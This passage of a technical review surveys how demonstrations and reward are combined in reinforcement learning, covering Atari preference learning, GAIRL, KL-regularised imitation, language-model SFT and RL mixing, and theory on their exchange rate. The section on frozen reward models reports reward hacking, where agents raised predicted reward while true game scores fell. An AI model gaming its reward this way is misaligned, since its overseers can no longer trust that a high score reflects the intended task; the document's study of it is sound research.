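The rate also depends on the learning algorithm. An earlier system that learned from preferences alone, using an RL algorithm called A3C, scored 13,000 in Q\*bert with 5,500 labels, while the preference-only agent in the table scored 5,800 with more labels. Measured against the A3C system, demonstrations would have appeared to add very little in Q\*bert. In Beamrider, the A3C system scored 10,000, more than twice the score of the agent with both signals. In Enduro, it scored zero and the agent with both signals did better.

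### What the human labels changed

People's labels worked about as well as synthetic ones in most games, better in Beamrider, and clearly worse in Breakout, Pong and Montezuma's Revenge. Mistakes explain some of the worse results, since 5 to 10 percent of the contractors' labels were wrong. When the experimenters added errors to synthetic labels at that rate, they did little harm in most games but a lot in Montezuma's Revenge.

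The contractors also tried to teach through their choices. In Montezuma's Revenge they marked down clips in which the character died, although the game's score does not penalise death, and the agent became passive. In Pong and Breakout they cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, so the agent sometimes let the ball drop to get an easy hit after the restart. In games that were hard to explore, they preferred clips in which the agent seemed to be heading somewhere, and the agent got stuck in repetitive behaviour as it pursued the resulting reward. A demonstration can show the agent where to go without this side effect, because it continues all the way to the destination.

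A peer reviewer whose comments appear on NIPS's page for *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018) worried that this reliance on synthetic labels might simply let the agent reconstruct the game's score. The same reviewer asked for a comparison between using annotators' time for labels and using it for more demonstrations, which would most directly test whether one can replace the other. Nine hours of labelling time would have been enough to record about 14 times as much play as the average game had.

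The runs with half the demonstrations suggest that more demonstrations would have added little to the combined method, but they don't show how much plain imitation would have improved with 14 times the data. Imitation did badly in most of the games, perhaps partly because it had only a few episodes to learn from.

### Demonstrations that hold the agent back

In Enduro, a driving game, more labels raised the score only when the agent had no demonstrations. The demonstrator played relatively poorly, and J_E kept pulling the agent back towards that play. This pull was probably strong, because Ibarz and colleagues scaled the predicted rewards to a standard deviation of 0.05 per step, while J_E required a margin of 1. A single slightly better step could therefore hardly outweigh the preference for the demonstrator's action.

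Two NIPS reviewers questioned keeping demonstrations in the buffer permanently, since the demonstrated behavior could be worse than the behavior the annotator prefers. Ibarz and colleagues had tried gradually reducing the weight of the imitation loss, J_E, during training. Scores rose in Enduro but fell in Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, where the agent still needed the demonstrations, so no single schedule suited both kinds of game. A designer who knows that the demonstrator is weak can reduce the weight, but that may be hard to know in advance for a new task.

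The automatic labels had the same weakness. For every 500 pairs that the annotator labelled at the start, the system generated 1,000 more by ranking a demonstrated clip above one of the agent's. These extra labels took no human time and helped in Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge, but they made results worse in Breakout. Good Breakout players break through the side of the wall of bricks and let the ball bounce around behind it, which the demonstrator never did. The labels trained the reward model to favour the demonstrator's ordinary play over whatever the agent was doing.

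Imitation could also fail for reasons unrelated to the demonstrator's skill. In the games that depended most on demonstrations, the agent's scores fell to zero when the experimenters blanked out the on-screen score slightly differently in the recordings than in the agent's own view.

### A reward model that stops learning

In the usual sequence, developers may fit the reward model once and not update it. To test this, Ibarz and colleagues froze the reward models from their most successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. Although these models had already learned from thousands of comparisons, the new agents did not do significantly better in any game than agents whose reward model learned along with them. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye they did much worse. Their predicted reward rose while their actual score fell, which is reward hacking, a risk with any imperfect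 reward.

If annotators keep labelling during RL, they see an exploit once the agent uses it often, and can mark it down. Ibarz and colleagues found lasting reward hacking only when the reward model was frozen. Even a large number of judgements collected before RL therefore cannot fully replace those collected during it. Demonstrations could not replace them either, because a demonstrator has no reason to show an exploit that only the agent has found.

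### Two smaller experiments with human trainers

People gave the reward in two smaller studies. *Improving Interactive Reinforcement Agent Planning with Human Demonstration* (Li, Gomez and colleagues, 2019) trained a TAMER agent to reach a goal in a maze of 30 squares. The agent planned by searching ahead along simulated paths, and the search updated only the squares on those paths. Without a demonstration, the agent therefore learned nothing useful about squares near the goal until it got there. The trainer could not help, because the agent had not yet done anything in those squares to judge. To address this, the trainer first steered the agent to the goal once. IRL turned this demonstration into an initial estimate of H(s, a), the trainer's approval, which the trainer then corrected with ordinary feedback.

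With the head start, the agent needed less feedback and fewer actions to learn the best route. When it gave substantial weight to future approval (γ of 0.9 or 0.99), it took three or four episodes instead of five to eight. When it gave future approval less weight or none (γ = 0), it learned about one episode sooner. A larger share of the feedback was also positive (30 percent instead of 18 percent at γ = 0, for example), which suggests that the agent made fewer wrong moves.

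This is weak evidence about replacement, because the single demonstration nearly solved the task. The agent always started from the same square, and the best route took 19 moves, so it could have succeeded by replaying a good demonstration. The trainer was one of the researchers and knew which version was which. Li and colleagues did not aim to solve the maze with either signal alone, and they leave the question of whether demonstrations and human reward are interchangeable to future work.

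GAIRL, which Huang, Juan and colleagues (2021) introduced in *GAN-Based Interactive Reinforcement Learning from Demonstration and Human Evaluative Feedback*, adds human reward to the reward that GAIL derives from demonstrations. The agent maximises

r(s, a) = r_GAIL(s, a) + αH(s, a).

r_GAIL comes from the classifier that compares the agent's behaviour with the demonstrator's, and H is a network trained on a person's feedback. The person gives +1 for good actions and −1 for bad ones, with larger numbers for reaching the goal or failing. α is small while the classifier is still learning. Once the classifier reliably separates the two kinds of behaviour, α increases and RL trains the policy on the sum.

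In six simulated control tasks, GAIRL came close to the best possible performance, even when the demonstrations were poor. GAIL's agents did about as well as the demonstrations or worse. Agents that used GAIRL's RL algorithm with only one part of the summed reward also fell short overall, so a better algorithm doesn't fully explain the gain. Agents trained on human reward alone eventually solved Cart Pole, but in Hopper, where a one-legged robot must hop forward, they did far worse than agents trained on the reward from demonstrations. Combining the two rewards worked better than using either alone in both Hopper and HalfCheetah.

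The human contribution is less clear than these results make it seem. Trained agents supplied the demonstrations, and the study's first authors gave the feedback. The system also labelled every demonstrated action as good when training H, so even the agent with "human reward alone" learned partly from demonstrations. Huang and colleagues chose α for each task based on results under the environment's true reward. In Hopper and HalfCheetah, performance fell when α went above 0.5. A developer without a true reward would have to choose α some other way.

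### A penalty for leaving the imitated policy

A third way to preserve the imitator's skill is to keep the imitated policy, π₀, and penalise the agent for departing from it. At each step the agent then receives

r(s, a) − α KL(π(· | s) ‖ π₀(· | s)).

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another, and α sets the strength of the penalty. The agent can still depart from π₀ if the extra reward outweighs the penalty. The penalty applies in every state the agent visits, while the imitation loss applies only in demonstrated states.

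That reach causes the problem that Rudner, Lu and colleagues (2022) analyse in *On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations*. Robot policies often choose each movement from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². The part of the penalty that depends on the difference between the means is

(μ − μ₀)² / (2σ₀²).

If the agent's average movement differs from the imitator's by 0.1, this term is 0.5 when σ₀² is 0.01 and 5 when σ₀² is 0.001. The pull back toward the imitator also becomes ten times as strong. The penalty therefore makes sense only if σ₀² is large wherever the imitator's predictions are unreliable.

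Neural networks trained by ordinary imitation, however, tend to use their capacity to fit the demonstrations, and their variance can shrink almost to zero in unfamiliar states. The penalty is then strongest where the imitator is least reliable. To isolate the effect, Rudner and colleagues fixed an imitator's average actions at a level that earned 60 percent of the best return and changed only the variance. With smaller variances, the updates became enormous, and learning slowed or failed.

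Their remedy replaces the imitator's network with a Gaussian process, a statistical model that becomes less certain the further a state is from the recorded ones. They tested it on a simulated hand opening a door, with 25 demonstrations and an environment reward only for success. In one comparison, all the imitators had the same average actions, which alone succeeded about 80 percent of the time. With the Gaussian process's variances, RL raised this to nearly 100 percent. With variances from standard neural-network methods, the penalty meant to preserve the imitator's skill destroyed most of it, and the agents never succeeded more than 20 percent of the time and eventually got worse. Setting a minimum variance of about 0.01 did not prevent this, because the variance still did not grow in unfamiliar states.

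A better imitator also needed fewer demonstrations. In HalfCheetah, a single demonstration worked as well as 15 when the reference policy was a Gaussian process. However, the Gaussian process required more computation. With 15,000 recorded steps, a training epoch took 46.5 seconds, compared with 12 for a neural network. With 1,000 steps, the Gaussian process took 16 seconds. These results show that demonstrations can reduce the practice an agent needs, but not how many human judgements they would save, because the reward came from the environment.

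### Mixing both into language-model training

Developers of language models have also combined the two kinds of loss. When OpenAI trained InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, it added a text-prediction term to the RL loss to limit the decline in the model's existing skills. Such methods usually need a coefficient to weight the added term. In *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm*, Song, Zhang and colleagues (2026) avoid the coefficient by expressing RL as imitation of the model's own successes, which a program identifies by checking each answer.

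For each question, the model writes several answers. Wrong answers get a weight of 0, and right answers get a weight of 1 divided by the share that were right. If two of eight answers are right, each gets a weight of 4. The weights average 1 over the eight answers, so a hard question counts as much as an easy one, provided that at least one answer is right. Demonstrations and other fixed text use the same imitation loss with a weight of 1, and the developer only has to choose how much of each kind of data to include at any time. One option is to train on all the demonstrations first and then only on the model's right answers.

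One experiment trained small models (124 million parameters) from scratch to solve reasoning puzzles, using worked solutions generated by a program as demonstrations. In the staged version, the model trained on general text, then on the solutions and finally with RL. In the mixed version, the solutions also appeared during the last part of training on general text and throughout RL. The best mixed models were more accurate after RL than the best staged ones, including on larger puzzles than either had trained on. But before RL, the staged model used as a reference was more accurate on the basic puzzles than any mixed model, so a model's accuracy after imitating demonstrations is a poor guide to how well it will learn from reward.

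At intermediate budgets, however, staged training was more accurate than mixed training for the same total computation. Song and colleagues also tried more mixtures than staged versions, which gave the mixed method more chances to produce the best result, and they averaged only two runs of each.

A second experiment used a model with 760 million parameters and RL on mathematical problems. The fixed data was broader, with web pages and code as well as mathematics and worked reasoning, so only part of it resembles demonstrations. Its share ranged from 0 to 5 percent. Adding it left mathematical accuracy about the same or slightly lower, but the model kept more of its earlier knowledge. At 5 percent, the model was also more likely to solve a problem at least once in several attempts. However, its first-attempt accuracy in programming fell as the share grew. Removing the fixed data halfway through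 RL recovered some of that accuracy but preserved less of what the model had learned from the data.

Song and colleagues then trained these models with RL on programming. On both tests, all the mixed models started out less accurate than the staged one but finished more accurate, and the 5 percent model did best. In the mathematics experiment, a penalty for diverging from the original model did not give the same benefits. When strong, it reduced forgetting but also held back mathematical learning. The penalty discourages any change in the model's answers, whereas continued training on old data discourages only changes that make that data less likely.

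Another test compared the shared loss with a separate coefficient for the fixed data. The shared loss was better on the basic puzzles and on the unusually large ones, while the separate coefficient often did better on those in between. The best coefficient varied between settings, so the main advantage of the shared loss may be that it needs less tuning.

### Demonstrations, corrections and reward on a robot

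Robots can also learn from corrections, a third signal alongside demonstrations and reward. Cycle-of-Learning lets a person take over while the agent is acting and permanently stores the intervention with the demonstrations, but its published tests did not measure the effect of these interventions. In Jiang and colleagues' 2026 system for two robot arms, only the specialist controllers learn from reward and interventions, while the general model imitates people first and then the specialists. An untrained critic therefore cannot damage the general model's existing skills. RL can still go wrong in a specialist, but the developer can discard that specialist before the general model imitates it.

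## How much demonstration to use before reward takes over

A developer who trains an agent on demonstrations first and reward afterwards has to decide how many demonstrations to collect and how long to train on them. Collecting more demonstrations takes more of a person's time. Training longer on the same demonstrations doesn't take more of that time, but it can leave an agent that improves little when it is later trained on reward. If the agent will also practise by finishing tasks that someone else began, the developer has to decide how much of each solution to show, because if the agent sees too much, the demonstrator will have done most of the work in the tasks it completes.

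### Why some demonstration may be needed

Language models often learn from automatically checked reward through group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model writes several answers to one question, and a program marks each answer right or wrong. Training then makes answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the rest less likely. If the answers are all wrong or all right, none scores above or below the average, and the model learns nothing from the question.

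If each answer is right with probability p, a group of eight contains at least one right answer with probability 1 − (1 − p)⁸.

| Chance that one answer is right | At least one right in eight | Both right and wrong answers in eight |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 5% | 33.7% | 33.7% |
| 20% | 83.2% | 83.2% |
| 50% | 99.6% | 99.2% |
| 90% | nearly 100% | 57.0% |

At a 1 percent success rate, the model learns from about one group in 13. If demonstrations first raise the rate to 20 percent, it learns from five groups in six. In a ten-step task, that means raising accuracy per step from 63 to 85 percent, so the imitator can still be quite poor. The developer could instead make the groups larger, but at a 1 percent success rate, each group would need 178 answers to have the same 83 percent chance of at least one success, and a person can't check that many answers to every question as a program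 easily can.

A person who compares an agent's attempts can help even when all of them fail, but only if some failures are visibly closer to success than others. Preferences alone were not enough in the game Montezuma's Revenge.

More computation can sometimes do the work of demonstrations. In *A Relative-Budget Theory for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Wachi, Kinoshita and colleagues (2026) analyse the ratio

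ξ = H / E[T],

where H is the most tokens the model may write and E[T] is the average number it needs to reach a correct solution. When ξ is close to 0, correct solutions are so rare that the number of attempts needed for learning grows without limit. When ξ is very large, learning is stable but each round adds little. In their experiments with automatically checked answers, models learned most efficiently when ξ was between 1.5 and 2. For example, a model that needs 8,000 tokens on average and has a limit of 2,000 has a ratio of 0.25. A limit of 14,000 raises the ratio to 1.75 without a single demonstration. But the theory covers only questions that the model would eventually solve, and leaves out those for which it lacks a necessary idea or fact.

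Experiments that skipped demonstrations mostly went badly. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Learning via Early Experience*, trained language models to shop on a simulated website, do household tasks in a text game and answer questions by searching. Before any training, the models completed less than 1 percent of the shopping tasks. GRPO from this starting point was unstable and gave the worst results in all three environments. In *ACLArena* (2026), the model needed demonstrations to learn how to use the search tool at all. On search tasks, RL without SFT first made it produce fewer responses in a valid format and more that ran past the length limit.

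Robots show the same pattern. *EXPERTGEN* (Xu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) tested RL without demonstrations on eight simulated tasks, such as lifting a banana or putting an object in a closed drawer, with a reward only for success. The robot never succeeded at six of the tasks, and succeeded in 0.4 and 1.5 percent of attempts at the other two.

### A theorem about the exchange rate

In *Demonstration-Regularized RL* (2023), Tiapkin and colleagues prove how much demonstrations can reduce the practice an agent needs. The agent first imitates N demonstrations, then trains with RL under a penalty for deviating from the imitated policy, as in the systems that Rudner and colleagues analysed. The task has S states and A possible actions, and each run, or episode, lasts H steps.

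The imitator gives action a in state s the probability

π₀(a | s) = (n(s, a) + 1) / (n(s) + A),

where n(s) is how often the demonstrations visit the state and n(s, a) is how often the demonstrator takes that action there. Suppose the demonstrator visits a state nine times and takes the same one of four actions every time. The imitator then chooses this action with probability 10/13, or 77 percent, and each of the others with probability 8 percent. In a state that the demonstrator never visits, it gives all four actions 25 percent. The penalty is therefore mild where the recordings contain no information, which avoids the problem that Rudner and colleagues found in neural networks.

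RL then looks for the policy with the highest return after subtracting λ times its distance from the imitator. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, added up over a run.) The demonstrator is a useful point of comparison. Suppose the demonstrator's return is within ε_E of the best possible and the demonstrator's distance from the imitator is D. The demonstrator's penalised return is then at least the best possible return minus ε_E and λD. If RL gets within ε_RL of the best penalised return, its policy can fall short of the best possible return by at most

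ε_E + ε_RL + λD.

With more demonstrations, the imitator gets closer to the demonstrator, and D shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N. The developer can therefore raise λ in proportion to N without increasing the shortfall.

A higher λ makes the RL stage easier. Without a penalty, a small error in the agent's estimate of two actions' values can make it switch completely from the better action to the worse one. With a penalty, the same error only shifts the probabilities slightly, and the loss grows with the square of the error divided by λ. The number of episodes needed for a final shortfall of ε is therefore of order 1/(λε), where an unpenalised agent needs order 1/ε². Since λ can grow in proportion to Nε, the total is of order

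1 / (ε²N),

multiplied by factors that depend on S, A and H.

For a given ε, the number of demonstrations times the number of episodes is constant, so the equal-performance curve is a hyperbola. If 10 demonstrations and 100,000 episodes are enough for some task, the curve continues as follows.

| Demonstrations | Episodes | Episodes that ten more demonstrations would save |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100,000 | 50,000 |
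| 20 | 50,000 | 16,667 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 909 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |

Each doubling of the demonstrations halves the number of practice episodes needed, so each doubling takes more of the demonstrator's time than the last and saves fewer episodes. To halve ε, the developer needs four times as many practice episodes, four times as many demonstrations, or twice as many of each.

The theorem applies to tasks with a finite number of states, or tasks whose rewards and transitions are linear in known features. The demonstrator must already be within ε/2 of the best possible return, which excludes the weak demonstrators that reward is supposed to surpass. In the finite case, the number of episodes grows with S³. For a language model, S is the number of possible texts, so the bound is useless as a forecast, although the 1/N pattern might still hold. The bound is an upper limit for one method, and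 another method might need fewer episodes. Without demonstrations, the number of episodes is still finite, of order 1/ε², so the true curve reaches the episode axis.

The theorem counts episodes of practice, which require no human effort if the task itself supplies the reward. In a second result, people state preferences between pairs of the imitator's runs, and the agent fits a reward model to these preferences before it starts to practise. The practice needed is again of order 1/(ε²N), but no one watches it. This guarantee requires at least about ζSA/ε preferences and H²SA/ε demonstrations.

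The constant ζ is large when the person's answers reveal little about how much better one run is than the other. Under the Bradley–Terry model, ζ is about 22,000 if a run has ten steps, each worth up to 1 point. It is this large because a person almost always prefers the better run, whether it is better by 9 points or 10.

Under this guarantee, demonstrations and preferences cannot replace each other. The guarantee requires a minimum number of each, and exceeding one minimum does not lower the other. This may result from how the proof works, since the minimums are sufficient but may not be necessary.

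Tiapkin and colleagues also point out that training on preferences would not improve on plain imitation if the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, because the required demonstrations are already enough for imitation to come within order ε of the best return. If the demonstrator is inconsistent and imperfect, imitation may only come within order √ε. When ε is 0.01, √ε is 0.1, so training on preferences can then make the shortfall about ten times smaller.

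### When more demonstrations stop helping

In practice, the benefit of more demonstrations can level off sooner than a hyperbola would suggest. Xu and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations for four of their robot tasks. The demonstrations came from scripts written by a language model, and these scripts often failed. The imitator was a diffusion policy, a network that turns random noise into movements. RL left this network unchanged and trained a second one to choose the noise, so the robot could only make movements that the imitator could have produced.

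After RL, performance was about the same with 200, 500 and 1,000 demonstrations. With 50, it fell to an average of 58.2 percent, from around 90 percent with 1,000. Apparently, the demonstrations only had to make the imitator succeed occasionally. In the closed-drawer task, the imitator succeeded in 0.5 percent of attempts, and RL raised this to 80.7 percent. At a 0.5 percent success rate, a group of eight attempts would nearly always contain no successes, but Xu and colleagues ran thousands of simulated robots at once, and 1,000 attempts would produce five successes on average. If a human had judged the attempts, the imitator would have had to succeed much more often before the switch to RL.

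The range of situations in the demonstrations also mattered. When every demonstration of lifting a banana started with the banana on the left half of the table, the imitator's success rate over the whole table fell from 69.8 to 39.2 percent. RL then raised it to 76.8 percent, still short of the nearly 100 percent that RL reached when the demonstrations covered the whole table.

A person can also make far fewer recordings than the robot trains on. In a task where a robot had to stack a banana on a can, it succeeded 67 percent of the time after training on scripted demonstrations and then RL. Xu and colleagues then had people record six demonstrations by remote control, and a program varied these to produce 1,000. The robot did substantially better with these, both before and after RL.

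In experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the agent's own practice replaced demonstrations without any external reward. At each state in a demonstration, the agent tries several other actions and observes what happens. In one version, it learns to predict the results of these actions before it imitates the demonstrator. In the other, it compares the results of its action and the demonstrator's, explains why the demonstrator's was better, and then trains on the explanation together with the demonstrator's action. If the agent clicks on a $30 red shirt and the demonstrator chose a $15 blue one, the agent might explain that the red shirt exceeds the customer's $20 limit.

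In the online shop, an agent trained with one eighth of the demonstrations did better than one that imitated them all. In the household game, half of the demonstrations were enough to do better. With all the demonstrations, both versions raised the success rate by about 11 percentage points in the shop and about 5 in the household game. To learn this way, the agent had to compare its actions with the demonstrator's, so practice replaced most of the demonstrations but still depended on the rest.

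Zhang and colleagues also turned the same data into preferences by labelling each demonstrator action as better than the agent's own. Training on these with DPO gave smaller gains (5.8 points in the shop and 2.3 in the household game) and broke down within tens of updates. Each label records only that the demonstrator's action was better, while the observed result of the agent's action also shows what was wrong with it. After RL, agents that had first learned from their own practice outperformed those that had only imitated, although the gap narrowed in some cases. Demonstrations that seem redundant when an agent can practise this way may still be useful when it goes straight from imitation to reward.

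Demonstrations are harder to replace when they supply facts. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) describes a simulated app with 231 screens, joined in a tree by 230 links that are marked with unfamiliar icons. This gives more than 53,000 pairs of start and destination. The demonstrations for SFT included every link but full routes from only part of the tree. In RL, a program then rewarded the model for choosing the right action, clicking in the right place, naming the right icon and using the right format. In a part of the tree where the model had never seen a full route, RL raised the share of correct steps on longer routes from 41.8 to 52.3 percent. But when the researchers changed the icons' pictures or names, overall accuracy was only 32 to 34 percent, with or without RL. Practice with reward helped the model combine links it knew, but did not help it with icons it had not seen. A demonstrator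 in such a task should therefore show every link once before repeating links in different routes.

### How long to imitate before switching

Once the demonstrations are recorded, the developer still has to choose how many epochs, or full passes through them, to train the agent for. *GUI Exploration Lab* compared models that started RL after one, two, three, four or five epochs of SFT. The model with one epoch earned the least reward at the start of RL but learned faster and ended with the most. According to the paper, longer imitation had made the other models too settled in their choices to explore.

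If longer imitation can do harm, a developer needs to know when to stop, and could judge this by how well the agent performs after SFT. To test this measure, Kang, Kuchnik and colleagues (2025), in *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training*, trained hundreds of language models on worked mathematical solutions written by stronger models, and then with automatically checked reward. Among versions of one 8-billion-parameter Llama model, accuracy after SFT explained 43 percent of the variation in accuracy after RL.

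One reason for the mismatch was training for too many epochs. A 12-billion-parameter Mistral model kept improving for up to four epochs of SFT, but its accuracy after RL stopped rising after two. SFT substantially raised a Qwen3 model's accuracy, but longer SFT led to lower accuracy after RL. This model would have done better without the demonstrations. It may already have learned the reasoning they contained during its earlier training, in which case they could only narrow what it tried.

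In most of their experiments, though, Kang and colleagues found that training twice on half the examples beat training once on all of them, both before and after RL. Both take the same amount of computation, but the first needs half as many demonstrations. Repetition can therefore replace some demonstrations, until it starts to make the agent's behavior less varied.

The choice of examples had a similar effect. Models trained on the shortest solutions improved fastest during SFT but performed worse after RL than models trained on randomly chosen solutions. Short solutions were closer to what the model already wrote, so they were easy to imitate but added little that RL could build on.

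Pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, is a better guide. Suppose one model has a 30 percent chance on every question, while another always solves 40 percent of the questions and never solves the rest. The second model scores higher on a single attempt. In 64 attempts, though, the first will almost certainly solve every question at least once, while the second will still solve 40 percent. RL can reinforce the first model's occasional successes, but the second model has none to reinforce on the other 60 percent of questions.

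To estimate Pass@k, researchers generate n answers, count the c correct ones and calculate

1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k answers out of n. If one answer in 256 is correct, the estimate for 64 attempts is 25 percent, because a random quarter of the answers contains the correct one a quarter of the time.

The table shows how well two measures taken after SFT predicted the ranking of models after RL. A rank correlation of 1 would mean a perfect prediction.

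| What differed between the SFT runs | Model | One attempt | 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| Number of examples and epochs | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | 0.94 |
| Choice of examples | Mistral | 0.70 | 0.98 |

Accuracy on one attempt was still a fairly good guide to the outcome, but not one to rely on alone. When the demonstrations all came from the same source, the loss on held-out demonstrations also predicted the outcome well. This loss began to rise when the model was memorising its examples, even while its accuracy was still improving, and models with a higher loss gained less from RL. A developer can therefore discard any version with both lower accuracy and a higher held-out loss, then choose among the rest by Pass@64.

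Kang and colleagues repeated the RL stage at least four times for each SFT model and counted the best result. This suits a developer who can do several runs, but a single run of each model could rank them differently. All of the tests were on mathematics.

*AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) suggests that a model's accuracy at the start of RL matters less when RL runs for a long time. In one pair of models, a gap of 6.6 percentage points on a mathematics competition after SFT shrank to 1.6 after long RL on mathematical problems. The models in another pair were about equal before and after RL. This fits the findings of Kang and colleagues if the weaker model in the first pair could already occasionally solve most of the problems that the stronger one could. Long RL can make up for low accuracy at the start, but probably not for a loss of alternative solutions.

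None of these experiments on when to switch used human judges. With human reward, switching early creates extra work, because people have to judge the poor attempts that a program could otherwise check with very little computation. The best time to switch may therefore be later when people give the reward.

### Showing only part of a solution

A developer can also spread demonstrations through the RL stage by showing the agent part of each solution and letting it learn the rest through practice. In a method Salimans and Chen described in 2018, the agent starts near the end of a demonstration. Once it regularly succeeds from there, it starts a little earlier, and this repeats until it can do the whole task from the beginning.

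In the task with ten steps and four actions at each, the agent would first start with nine steps done. It needs an average of 2.5 attempts to find the last action. It then starts with eight steps done and, since it already knows the last action, again needs 2.5 attempts on average. All ten stages take about 25 attempts, compared with half a million or more without the demonstration. The person judges only whether each complete attempt succeeded, yet she makes the same number of judgements as when she judges every step.

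In this simple task, copying the demonstration would have been enough. Moving the start is more useful when the agent can't reproduce the demonstration exactly, because it then practises recovering from its own errors close to the goal. It can also find a better ending than the demonstrator's. The method requires starting the agent partway through a task. This is easy in a simulator, but with a real robot, someone may have to put the cup and the arm back in place before every attempt.

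For a language model, the equivalent is to supply the first part of a correct answer, called a prefix, and let the model write the rest. Suppose an answer takes ten steps, and a model gets each step right 63.1 percent of the time and writes eight answers to each question.

| Steps shown | Chance that one answer succeeds | Groups with both right and wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 8% |
| 5 | 10% | 57% |
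| 7 | 25% | 90% |
| 9 | 63% | 97% |

If the model is shown nine steps, nearly every group is useful for training, but only for learning the last step. It practises the whole task when it is shown none, but it seldom succeeds. A sensible schedule would keep the success rate in a middle range by shortening the prefix as the model improves. Wachi and colleagues cite earlier systems that chose whole questions in a similar way. One aimed for questions that the model answered correctly about half the time, and another kept those with a success rate between 20 and 80 percent.

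A model's success rate with help can overstate its skill. With nine steps shown, even a model that guesses at random is right 25 percent of the time, so the developer has to test the model without the prefix. The developer also has to decide whether to train on the prefix. If training covers only the part the model wrote, the model may never learn to produce the opening, but including the prefix means the model is partly imitating again.

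Help can also come when the model gets stuck. *AIPO* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2026) lets a language model consult three helpers, also language models, while it works on a problem. One checks an intermediate conclusion, one supplies background knowledge and one solves a smaller part of the problem. The reward depends on an automatic check. A model that can solve the problem alone doesn't need to ask for help, so the amount of demonstration adjusts to each attempt.

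Liu and colleagues train the model on the helpers' words as well as its own. Normally, the size of each update would be proportional to π, the probability the model already gives the helper's word, so the least likely words would have almost no effect. DFT had the same weakness on medical questions. AIPO therefore sets a minimum weight and uses it whenever π is lower. If the minimum were 0.1, a word with a probability of 0.001 would count a hundred times as much as it would under π alone.

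The knowledge helper is given the reference answer when it writes its documents, so the final test without help is especially important. When Liu and colleagues removed all the helpers for that test, the model still did better in mathematics, science, programming and puzzles than models trained with ordinary RL or on complete expert solutions. It also solved additional problems with the same number of attempts, which suggests that it had learned some of what the helpers provided.

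Xu and colleagues tested how far to reduce a teacher's help during imitation. The teacher was a policy already trained by RL, and the learner was a second policy that saw only camera data. The teacher controlled all of the practice runs at first, and its share then fell steadily to a chosen final level. On a real robot, the second policy lifted a banana in 75 percent of trials when the teacher's final share was 20 percent, compared with 65 percent when the share fell to zero, 63.3 percent when it stopped at 40 percent and 55 percent when the teacher kept full control. The percentages would fit 60 trials for each setting. If so, the ten-point advantage over removing the teacher completely could easily be due to chance. The 20-point advantage over keeping it in full control is more convincing. In simulation, all the schedules had worked about equally well, so a developer who tested only there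 would have had no reason to withdraw the teacher.

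## Whether imitation and reward produce the same agent at the same score

All agents on an equal-performance curve get the same score on their training task, but they may behave differently when the task changes or lose different skills during training. If they do, a developer who replaces demonstrations with reward at the measured exchange rate gets a different agent. The evidence comes mostly from language models, and a program computed the reward in every experiment here except InstructGPT's.

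### Two tasks with changed rules

The slogan in this debate, *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes*, is the title of a 2025 paper by Chu, Zhai and colleagues. They trained an 11-billion-parameter Llama model that reads text and images on two tasks. In the first, the model sees four playing cards and has to write an equation that equals 24, using each card once. The jack, queen and king all counted as 10 in training but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test, and the prompt always stated the current rule. In the second, the model follows written directions through city streets. It trained with compass directions such as "northeast" but had to use relative ones such as "slightly left" in the test.

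Every model started with some SFT. Chu and colleagues then continued training with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each. The table shows the share of card problems solved, or of navigation steps taken correctly, under the changed rules.

| Task | Before the second stage | After more SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, as text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards, as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
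| Navigation, as text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Navigation, with images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

Changing what the model saw had a similar effect. After training on black suits, the model's success with red suits rose from 23.6 to 41.2 percent with RL and fell to 13.7 percent with SFT. After training on routes in New York, its success in other cities rose from 16.7 to 77.8 percent with RL and fell to 11.1 percent with SFT.

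A model that always treats a king as 10 fits every demonstration and earns full reward throughout training, so the reward gave no more information about the new card rule than the demonstrations did. RL's advantage must therefore come from something other than information about the goal. The navigation results suggest that SFT's problem may be forgetting more than a failure to generalise. Before the second stage, the model already took 80.8 percent of steps correctly with relative directions, and the extra SFT destroyed that skill.

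Much of RL's gain seems to come from practice at revising answers. During RL, a program told the model what was wrong with its answer, and the model could try again. With only one check per problem, RL improved performance under the new card rule by 0.48 percentage points, compared with 5.99 points when the program checked up to ten times. With cards as images, SFT also did worse than RL under the original rule, so the two models did not have the same score. Without any SFT, every RL run on the card game failed because the program could not score the model's rambling answers.

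### When imitation generalises

Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, reply that whether SFT generalises depends on the length of training, the data and the model. They trained Qwen3-14B, a 14-billion-parameter model, on about 20,000 mathematical solutions written by a larger model, after a program had checked the answers. Each solution included long working, in which the larger model tried an approach, checked it and sometimes turned back.

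Ren and colleagues found that after one pass through the data, the model was much better at mathematics but little better at programming or science, and worse at following instructions. After eight passes, the other skills were above their starting level, although several had dipped first. A researcher who stopped early would therefore have agreed with earlier reports that SFT does not generalise. The model's answers were longest around the dip, when it often explored unproductive paths, and became shorter as its accuracy recovered.

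The choice of demonstrations mattered just as much. The table gives the accuracy of the same model after eight passes through different sets of about 20,000 examples.

| Training data | Mathematics | Programming | Science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.8% | 37.5% | 44.1% | 64.2% |
| Checked solutions with long working | 95.1% | 55.1% | 63.3% | 68.9% |
| The same solutions without the working | 82.4% | 40.3% | 48.3% | 71.7% |
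| A number puzzle with long working | 91.5% | 43.8% | 53.0% | 61.3% |
| Short solutions written by people | 74.8% | 20.4% | 38.4% | 52.8% |

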